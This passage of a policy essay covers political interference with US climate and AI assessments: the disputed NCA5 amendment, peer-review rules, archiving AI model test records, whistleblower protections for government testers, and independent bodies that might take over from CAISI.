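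Accounts differ on how much this changes the report. Olohan calls NCA5 "now retired". Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, thinks the amendment would effectively remove the highest scenarios. The quoted wording supports a narrower reading, in which the original text stays and the government tells agencies how to treat part of it.

The government has a respectable scientific argument. In April 2026 the group that designs emission scenarios for the world's climate models published its plan for the next round, concluding that the old high-emissions pathway "has become implausible", as quoted in Hoodline's *Scientists Kill Doomsday Climate Scenario as Washington Sweats the Fallout* (2026). Matthew Wielicki, the program's new director, told Olohan that these scenarios began as stress tests for models and somehow became the expected future. *RCP8.5*, by the Competitive Enterprise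 Institute, a think tank that opposes most climate regulation, says tens of thousands of studies rely on them.

One critic, the Rutgers University climate scientist Kopp (2026), agrees in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* that the scenarios are not central or likely. He explains that researchers chose RCP8.5 to match the 90th percentile of the no-policy forecasts available in 2007. In a recent set of projections, the median radiative forcing for 2100 is 5.1 watts per square meter, and the chance of exceeding 8.5 is 0.5%.

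*The Worst Case Is Still on the Table* (Dessler, 2026) disputes the claim that the Fifth National Climate Assessment (NCA5) misused the RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 scenarios. It found 113 mentions of them in 98 passages. NCA5 describes the pathway as "very high" in 84 of those passages and "high" in six, gives no label in eight, and never calls it business as usual. This is strong evidence about the labels but weaker evidence against Wielicki's complaint that many chapters rely on these scenarios, because a search for the technical names misses a table labeled only "very high".

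The National Academies' reviewers support both sides. In 2023 they praised the draft for using terms such as "intermediate" and "very high", but they also found its projections inconsistent and asked whether anyone had told the authors which scenario to use (National Academies' comments on the front matter). In Climate.us' *A response from former USGCRP leaders* (2026), people who used to run the program partly answer that question, saying that nobody told the authors which science to consider. That freedom protected the authors from political steering, but it probably also made the chapters uneven.

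Dessler and Kopp also argue that an unlikely scenario can be useful. Dessler ran a simple climate model with 841 sets of plausible settings, each consistent with the warming so far. With intermediate emissions, 0.5% of the runs (about four) ended the century warmer than the typical run with very high emissions, which reached around 4°C. He concludes that such temperatures remain possible even if very high emissions are no longer possible. Engineers who design dams and flood walls routinely plan for events that rare. Kopp adds that NCA5 often describes what happens at a given level of warming, whatever the emissions, and that modelers need high-emission runs to get enough examples of a 4°C world.

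The amendment is also one-sided. *Trump Administration Moves to Amend National Climate Study* (Pacenza, Stoll and Chernila, 2026) reports that it has no caveat for the lowest-emissions scenario. Kopp considers that scenario even less likely than the highest-emissions one. An official concerned only with plausibility would have flagged both scenarios.

The government cites an April 2026 paper for its objection to NCA5's emphasis on extreme scenarios, but the objection is older. *NCA5 Critique Report* (2025), a July 2025 draft released through the lawsuit over the Climate Working Group, already raised it. The group's *CWG Proposal to Reform NCA Process* called for the next assessment to reject "implausible or outlier scenarios". Supporters of the objection may have seen early what the modelers later accepted, they may have been looking for a reason to criticize NCA5, or both.

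### The review rules for influential reports

The Information Quality Act of 2000 told the White House budget office to set standards for the accuracy of what agencies publish, and the office issued a peer-review bulletin a few years later. The bulletin's strictest rules apply to a "highly influential scientific assessment", meaning one that could have an effect of more than $500 million in a year, that is novel, controversial or precedent-setting, or that is of significant interest to several agencies.

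*Implementation of Federal Guidelines and Best Practices for Highly Influential Scientific Assessments* (Crimmins, Lamb and colleagues, 2024) describes what the rules require and what NCA5's authors did. An agency must choose independent reviewers, check them for conflicts of interest, and publish their names, instructions and report along with its own response. NCA5 had about 500 authors, and the National Academies selected its 18 peer reviewers. The public had 81 days to comment on the main draft, and the authors answered every comment. A 2019 budget office memo, issued during Trump's first term, says influential information needs a second peer review if it changes significantly after the first.

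| | NCA5 | Proposed amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Named authors | About 500 | None |
| Peer review | 18 reviewers, published report | None apparent |
| Time for public comment | 81 days on the main draft | 15 days |
| Limit on comments | Not a feature critics raised | 3,500 words |
| Replies | To every comment | None promised |

The column on the amendment draws on Dessler and on the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration Interference on Climate Assessment, Supports Scientists* (2026), which summarizes a letter from several states. The attorneys general also thought the text looked as if it was written with AI, but that is a guess. The amendment is plainly controversial, and it has a large effect because it tells every federal agency to stop planning around a set of results. These are reasons for a second review, even though the government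 could answer that a note on how to use old findings doesn't change them.

If the administration breaks the rules for such assessments, it is less certain to lose in court than Dessler suggests. Courts have generally held that the Information Quality Act gives private parties no right to sue, and the bulletin says it creates no such rights. The states have a more promising argument, that the amendment would be arbitrary if an agency adopted and relied on it. Somebody would probably have to wait to challenge a specific agency decision, such as lowering a flood standard.

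Comments closed on 9 September 2026, and by early December the program had apparently not published a final version. The administration is free to publish its criticism beside the report under its own name, as the Energy Department did when it criticized the 2025 energy outlook. Kopp wants the program to weigh the new research on scenarios in the sixth assessment, with full review. But editing NCA5's text, or attaching unsigned instructions to it, would put the government's view under the names of authors who never agreed to it.

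### What to store with an AI assessment

Anyone can check an old climate finding against new measurements, but a company can withdraw or suspend an AI model at any time, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Outsiders can then no longer repeat tests of the model, and can check the published scores only against the files stored with them.

GLM-5.2 has two different published ExploitBench scores, which already illustrates the problem. With the records of both runs, a reader could find out in an afternoon why the scores differ.

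For a test to be repeatable, the testers have to record the exact version of the model, because companies often change a model's behavior without changing its name. They should also record the date, the hidden instructions the company gives the model, the settings, and whether the safeguards were on. They need to keep the tasks, the tools the model could use, the full transcript of each attempt, and the code that scored the answers. They also need to keep any failed or discarded runs, because an official could change the score by leaving out a few bad ones.

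Transcripts are the most valuable of these files once a model is no longer available. With them and the scoring code, an outsider can rescore every answer, although nobody can ask the model a new question. Transcripts also take up little storage. The hypothetical assessment with 40 hacking tasks and five attempts at each produces 200 transcripts. If each is a million tokens long (tokens are the short pieces of text that models process), at about four characters per token, the whole set takes up about 0.8 gigabytes.

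| Item | Use to a later reader | Who should hold it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, test plan and list of corrections | Shows what the testers found and what changed | The office's website, the deposit libraries and the National Archives | Permanently |
| Transcripts and scoring code | Allows the answers to be scored again | CAISI, with a copy at the Government Accountability Office | Ten years, then a review |
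| Tasks and tools | Allows the same test on another model | CAISI and UK AISI, then the public once the test is retired | Ten years after last use |
| Open-weight model | Allows the whole test to be repeated | CAISI and the National Archives | Permanently |
| Closed model | Allows a repeat with the company's help | The developer, under its testing agreement | Ten years after the test |

The ten-year period is a judgment call. It allows for the six years people usually have to sue a federal agency, and for the chance that a dispute over who knew about a model's dangers starts several years after the test. The period should be longer for open-weight models because downloaded copies never expire. Storage is no obstacle for these models either, since one with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on an ordinary hard disk.

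Closed models are the hardest to archive, because no company will willingly hand over its most valuable file. The testing agreement could instead require the developer to keep the tested version and let CAISI record its hash, so that later testers could confirm they had the same version. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights, or learned parameters, of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, but that promise doesn't protect them if the company closes, and it doesn't cover tested versions that were never released.

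Some transcripts are too dangerous to copy widely. If a chatbot gave testers a working recipe for anthrax, each extra copy of the transcript would make theft more likely. The office should keep these files in only one or two secure places and consider destroying them at the ten-year review. If it destroyed them, it would keep the scores and a note of what it had destroyed and why.

CAISI's transcripts and scoring files are very probably federal records already, so staff can't lawfully delete them at will. But the commerce secretary's department would propose the schedule for how long to keep them, and an approved schedule could allow their destruction after a few years. CAISI should therefore ask the US National Archives for a separate schedule for model tests that states how long the records must be kept. Britain's National Archives routinely copies government websites to its web archive,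 which would protect UK AISI's published pages but not the files behind them.

AI reports also need a firmer version of the notice rule. An office that wanted to withdraw an assessment would announce it 30 days ahead, give a reason that concerns the evidence or a named secret, and leave the old text at the same address with the label "withdrawn". Medical journals also keep retracted papers online with a label. A hurried buyer may copy a score from a wrong report and miss the label, so it has to appear on every page and beside every table.

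For smaller changes, CAISI and UK AISI could publish errata like NCA5's. The update to the Kimi K3 page would have needed perhaps three more lines, giving the old figure, the new figure and the reason for the change.

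## Leaks, whistleblowers and reports published outside government

Archives and hashes don't help readers if officials never release a report. When the complaint system also fails, someone inside the government can still give the findings to Congress, a watchdog or the press, or people outside can repeat the work.

### Rick Piltz and the climate edits

Rick Piltz resigned in March 2005 after ten years in the office that coordinated federal climate research. He took boxes of files home, got advice from the Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that helps whistleblowers, and then called The New York Times, according to Inside Climate News' *Whistleblower's Revenge*. *A Passing* (2014), a New York Times blog post written after Piltz's death, recalls that people at the EPA, NASA and elsewhere had already described political interference with climate science. Piltz's files included drafts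 with Philip Cooney's handwritten changes, which were much harder to dismiss than an employee's opinion.

The Times published the story on its front page on 8 June 2005, and Cooney resigned two days later. Two Democrats, Senator John Kerry and Representative Henry Waxman, asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Whistleblower Reveals Bush Administration Altered Climate Change Reports*. Piltz later gave Congress testimony with 25 exhibits, and the House oversight committee counted Cooney's edits in a 16-month inquiry.

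The leak exposed the edits and led to one official losing his job. It did much less to correct the documents, since the research plan apparently kept the edited wording.

After resigning so that he could speak freely, Piltz went nine months without income or benefits. He cashed in his retirement savings and borrowed against his house to start Climate Science Watch, a group that monitored how officials used climate research. Four years after the leak, he was earning a third less than he had in government. The whistleblower law would not have helped him much, because it protects employees from retaliation and nobody had retaliated against him.

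### Rick Bright's complaint

Rick Bright stayed in the government and used the complaint system. He directed the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which funds the development of vaccines and drugs for emergencies within the health department. In 2020 he disclosed that chloroquine and hydroxychloroquine could be unsafe for COVID patients and had not been shown to work. He also raised concerns about political and industry influence on the department.

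Bright said that on 20 April the department transferred him to a "less impactful position" at the National Institutes of Health, as Michigan Public (2020) reported. He filed a complaint on 5 May with the Office of Special Counsel (OSC), a federal agency that investigates retaliation against government employees. OSC found "reasonable grounds" to believe the administration had retaliated, according to The Hill's *Whistleblower scientist settles complaint over Trump COVID-19 response*. Bright then updated his complaint, accusing senior officials of trying to discredit him in his new job as well.

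Bright's case ended in August 2021, 15 months after he filed it and under a new president. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *OSC Announces Settlement Agreement Between HHS and Former BARDA Director* (2021) calls the settlement "a good outcome". Wolfe reported for Reuters that Bright would get back pay and damages, according to his lawyer, Debra Katz, but that neither side disclosed the details. The agreement covered only the retaliation, and Katz said the investigation into his wider allegations about the pandemic response was still open.

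The complaint got Bright compensation but didn't change policy on the drugs. The FDA withdrew its emergency authorization for them in June 2020, while his case was pending, because it concluded they were unlikely to work.

OSC can also require an agency to investigate the alleged wrongdoing itself, and then send the result to the president and Congress. It did this in another case about BARDA, after an anonymous whistleblower said that the health department was diverting money that Congress had meant for BARDA. On 27 January 2021, OSC reported that the department had misused millions of dollars over the previous decade, under both Obama and Trump (U.S. Office of Special Counsel, *HHS Misused Millions of Dollars Intended for Vaccine Research, Emergency Preparedness*, 2021). The procedure kept the whistleblower anonymous and established the facts. But the case number, DI-16-3098, suggests that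 the complaint dates from 2016, at least four years before the report. A similar complaint about an AI assessment would probably still be open when the model was no longer in use.

### Which disclosures US law protects

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 forbids agencies to punish most federal employees for disclosing what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or rule, gross mismanagement, gross waste of money, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In 2012 Congress clarified that this protection can cover disclosures of research censorship, which it defined as any effort to "distort, misrepresent, or suppress" research, analysis or technical information. For the disclosure to be protected, the employee must reasonably believe that the censorship is, or will cause, one of the wrongs listed above. The law generally doesn't protect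 disclosures about lawful policy decisions.

A CAISI tester who disclosed that an official had changed a failed safety test to a pass would have a strong claim to protection. A tester who disclosed the June 2026 halt would have a weaker claim, because no statute required CAISI to publish. That tester would have to argue that hiding a particular finding endangered the public, or that the halt broke a rule such as the publication duty in the Gold Standard Science order.

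An employee may go to the press unless a statute specifically forbids the disclosure or an executive order requires secrecy. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court sided with an air marshal who told a reporter about a plan to remove marshals from some flights. His agency's regulations forbade the disclosure, but the Court held that a regulation does not count as a law for this purpose. By the same reasoning, the Commerce Department could not remove protection from CAISI's staff just by writing its own ban on talking to reporters.

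The Trade Secrets Act is a bigger obstacle for AI testers. It makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's confidential business information without authorization, and a developer could argue that such information includes test scores for a model it lent to CAISI. The confidentiality clause in H.R. 9363, the House bill on CAISI, would strengthen that argument. A separate law protects contractors' employees who disclose information to Congress, inspectors general and certain other officials, but not to the press.

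An employee who gives classified information to the press loses whistleblower protection and may go to prison. The employee can still take it to an inspector general or OSC, or to Congress if the agency that classified it is outside the intelligence community and it reveals no intelligence sources or methods. The limit on going to Congress matters for AI because Executive Order 14409 gives a central role to the National Security Agency, which is an intelligence agency. A tester could take a finding classified by the commerce secretary to the House Science Committee, but would have to take a finding classified by the NSA to an inspector general or OSC first. The NSA's own staff have separate protections, which the executive branch enforces on itself.

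A leaked AI report would also be harder to authenticate than Piltz's drafts, because a file of scores has no handwriting and few outsiders could rerun the test. The leaker might also have an early version with a mistake the testers later fixed. A published hash would show whether the leaked file was the finished report, if the leaker also supplied the random value.

### The watchdogs since 2025

The whistleblower law depends on agencies that the president now largely controls. Trump dismissed the head of the Office of Special Counsel, Hampton Dellinger, in February 2025, although the statute allowed removal only for cause. A judge reinstated Dellinger, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect, and he dropped the case in March. Trump also dismissed Cathy Harris, a member of the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears employees' appeals. The board then lacked a quorum to decide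 appeals for much of 2025. Trump's earlier dismissals of inspectors general weakened another route for whistleblower complaints.

Presidential control of the Office of Special Counsel (OSC) has a democratic justification, since the president is elected to answer for the executive branch and the head of OSC is not. But whistleblowers often accuse presidential appointees, and after *Trump v. Slaughter*, an OSC head who pursued such a case too hard would have little legal protection from dismissal.

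Some staff may also lose the law's protection altogether, because it excludes policy-making posts. Anyone the administration moves into the revived category for staff who influence policy would have to rely on rules that their own agency enforces.

Career staff at OSC and the board still handle cases. Even before these changes, Bright waited 15 months for a settlement. A CAISI tester considering a disclosure would be sensible to see a lawyer first, keep to unclassified material, and go to an inspector general or a congressional committee before a reporter.

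### Climate reports written outside government

On 2 May 2025, the week the administration dismissed the contributors to the sixth National Climate Assessment (NCA), the American Geophysical Union (AGU) and the American Meteorological Society invited papers for a joint collection on climate change in the United States. They offered space in more than 29 journals. In its announcement, AGU (2025) said the collection "does not replace the NCA". The societies opened submissions that September, with peer review, free access for readers, and lower fees for authors who couldn't pay.

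The first paper came out on 22 September 2026, almost 17 months after the announcement. It is a commentary in which 175 volunteer authors, most of whom had worked on earlier US climate assessments, list the research that future assessments will need. The list includes more work on how hazards combine, such as when one disaster weakens the infrastructure that has to withstand the next. AMS's *First Paper Published in the U.S. Climate Collection* (2026) describes the collection as "not an assessment itself".

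The delay is understandable because the authors were unpaid and had no legal deadline, and journals judge papers one at a time, while the NCA has a staff that combines hundreds of studies into chapters on every region. Costa Samaras, one of the paper's lead authors, had been among those dismissed. SEJ's *After Trump Scraps Key Climate Report, Scientists Plow Ahead Anyway* (2026) quotes him as saying that climate science must advance "even if it's not politically favored". The collection will help, but a mayor who needs one authoritative answer about flooding would still find much more in the 2023 assessment.

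Keeping an existing report going is easier than starting again. According to AGU (2026), the Arctic Report Card, a yearly peer-reviewed assessment that NOAA had long published, will continue under its independent editorial team with AGU's support. People who want to produce their own assessments can also learn from former assessment authors and staff, who explain their work in a set of papers introduced by *Innovations in the climate assessment development process* (Crimmins, Avery and colleagues, 2025).

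The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, private bodies that advise the government under a federal charter, worked much faster. On 7 August 2025, nine days after the EPA proposed repealing the 2009 endangerment finding, they announced a review of the evidence on greenhouse gases. They published it 41 days later, on 17 September, and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that the evidence for it had become stronger.

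The Academies usually work at the request of an agency or Congress, and the sponsor pays (Inside Climate News, *National Academies Will Review Endangerment Finding Science*). They paid for the endangerment finding review from their own endowments, so no official could cancel the contract. The committee used widely available datasets, published research and more than 200 public comments (listed in National Academies, 2025). It included a former consultant to oil and gas companies and a former Chevron researcher, and the reviewers included Tim Gallaudet, acting head of NOAA in Trump's first term, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. The EPA still went ahead with repealing the finding.

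### Pressure on the National Academies

James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House oversight committee, asked for the Academies' records on the review in September 2025 and received nearly 1,500 pages. In a letter of 28 August 2026, Comer (2026) accused the Academies of deciding the result in advance. He demanded more documents, including minutes of closed meetings, and threatened to compel their release.

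Part of his case is weak. He quotes the phrase "beyond scientific dispute" as evidence that the Academies had decided the outcome at the start, and says it comes from the press release that announced the review. His footnote cites the release of 17 September, which announced the finished report. Other evidence is more awkward for the Academies. A week before the review began, their president, Marcia McNutt, wrote to a donor that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". The Academies also kept one scientist off the committee because of concerns about bias, then chose her as a peer reviewer. None of this shows that the findings are wrong, but the Academies would have been in a stronger position if they had publicly explained why they chose her.

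On 31 December 2025, the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains federal judges, published a new edition of a scientific manual for judges, the first to include a chapter on climate science. Republican state attorneys general complained that the authors favored people who were suing oil companies, and the judicial center removed the chapter in early February. Twenty-one state attorneys general (2026) then asked the Academies to remove it too, but the Academies kept it online.

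The pressure then moved to the Academies' funding. *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process* (Clark, 2026) reports that attorneys general asked the administration in March to revoke federal grants, and that House Republicans asked in May for an inquiry into whether to bar the Academies from federal funding. In July Trump posted that he was ordering officials to look at the Academies' grants and contracts. On 7 August, 19 days after his post, the Academies took the chapter down.

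The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual* (2026) cites "questions about the processes used to develop the chapter" as the reason. The academy said an independent review would examine those processes, not the validity of climate science. A spokesperson expected the review to finish by the fall.

The questions about process had some basis. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, says that more than 40% of the text in the chapter's sections on attributing extreme weather came, word for word or lightly edited, from a 2020 article led by Michael Burger. Burger directs a climate law center at Columbia University and is a lawyer at a firm that represents cities suing oil companies. Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, who wrote the chapter, had written the article with him, so they were partly reusing their own work, but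 Burger was not a named author of the chapter. Wentz and Horton said that scientists, judges and staff had reviewed the chapter under the same standards as the rest of the manual, according to Scientific American's *National Academy of Sciences pulls climate chapter from judges’ manual*.

The Academies could have left the chapter online, labeled as under review. They had resisted removing it for almost six months, and I think the threat to their funding probably decided the timing, though no document proves it. Removing the chapter didn't satisfy the critics, and three weeks later Comer worried that the review would be a "performative whitewashing". An outside body can pay for one report from its endowment and still depend on the government for much of its other work.

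### Why outsiders can't easily rebuild an AI assessment

The Academies' committee could work quickly because its evidence was already public. Many countries measure temperature, sea level and carbon dioxide, and different research groups check each other's results. Anyone who doubts a chart can download the data and redraw it. Some of the best measurements come from NASA and NOAA, so outside researchers would have less to work with if the government stopped collecting them, but the existing records would remain.

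Evidence about a leading AI model comes from running it, and the company controls who can do that. Unless the model is open-weight, outsiders can usually run only the public version, with its safeguards on.

In the invented assessment, the model solved 26 of 40 hacking tasks, or 65%. Suppose the testers had switched off its safeguards, and an outsider then gives the same tasks to the public version, which refuses 30, attempts ten and solves six. The outsider could report a success rate of 15%, counting refusals as failures, or 60%, counting only the attempted tasks. The 60% figure is very uncertain, because the Wilson interval for six out of ten runs from 31 to 83%. The model also probably refused the most dangerous tasks, so the outsider has learned nothing about its ability to do them. A thief who stole the model and removed its safeguards would have the version that solved 65% of the tasks.

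The company can also suspend an outsider's account in the middle of a test. Outsiders can therefore check a government's claim that a public model has weak safeguards much more easily than they can check how dangerous the model would be without safeguards.

### Who could take over from CAISI

Private evaluators are the most obvious replacement. They don't answer to a minister, and the Center for Democracy and Technology notes that outside assessment can reduce the conflict of interest when companies test their own products. But evaluators depend on the company for access, and it may ask for something in return. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced models, disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. METR added that this was not true of its other reports. A company with that power can demand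 changes or block publication, as a political appointee can during clearance, and no public records law applies to it.

Funding is a second difficulty. An evaluator that charges the developer has a reason to please it, and one that relies on donors may struggle to keep up with new models.

UK AISI is better equipped than any private group, and it already tests American models. But developers give it access voluntarily, and the White House's request in September 2026 put that access in doubt for several weeks. An administration that wanted to silence CAISI could repeat that request, and the companies would have to weigh their relations with the British government against their relations with the US government.

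The International AI Safety Report would be harder for one government to stop. Countries that attended Britain's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park commissioned the series, and Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. More than 100 experts contributed to the February 2026 edition. An advisory panel with members nominated by 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations gave "technical feedback only", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026). Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) write that the experts had "full discretion" over the content. Governments could therefore comment on the report but, unlike with the IPCC's summaries, could not veto a sentence.

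A government can easily ignore a report it never approved. China and other countries nominated panel members for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, but the United States did not, although the 2025 edition named the US Commerce Department. Bengio said that the United States gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. The Commerce Department did not explain the decision. The administration may have objected to the content, or it may simply have been withdrawing from another international project, as it had from the Paris climate agreement.

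The report also can't replace CAISI's tests, because it summarizes existing research and doesn't involve testing models. If CAISI and UK AISI published less, the next edition would have less to summarize. UK AISI also provides the report's secretariat, so Britain could weaken the report by cutting that support. The UN's new scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, also summarizes research and doesn't test models. Its 40 members have presented a first report, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

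In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Developers that opted in would pay fees into the system, so they couldn't choose a friendly auditor or stop paying a strict one. Garcia and Siegel Singh are right that a company shouldn't choose its own auditor, but they exaggerate when they say that safety claims rely "entirely" on tests by companies and the vendors those companies select, since CAISI and UK AISI also test models.

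They also argue that *Slaughter* makes independent testing by federal agencies less realistic, and that the government should therefore oversee private auditors instead. This would give officials less direct control over the findings, but a president could still dismiss the head of the clearinghouse, and a successor could accredit more agreeable auditors. The four main recommendations cover oversight, accreditation, funding and the assignment of audits, and none requires publication. A developer that expected a bad result could also decide not to opt in.

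| Substitute | Who grants access to models | Who pays | Who can block publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private evaluators | The developer | Donors, the developer or another client | The developer, if the contract requires its approval |
| UK AISI | The developer, which the White House can press to refuse | British taxpayers | The institute's leaders and British ministers |
| International AI Safety Report | Nobody, since its authors don't test models | The British government, through the secretariat | The expert authors; governments only comment |
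| Proposed clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | Developers, through fees | Whoever the law creating it names |

Without waiting for Congress, private evaluators could refuse any contract that requires the developer's approval of the text, and allow only a short correction period like the one proposed for CAISI. Some developers would turn them down, but evaluators could still test the public version and say in the report that the company had refused deeper access.
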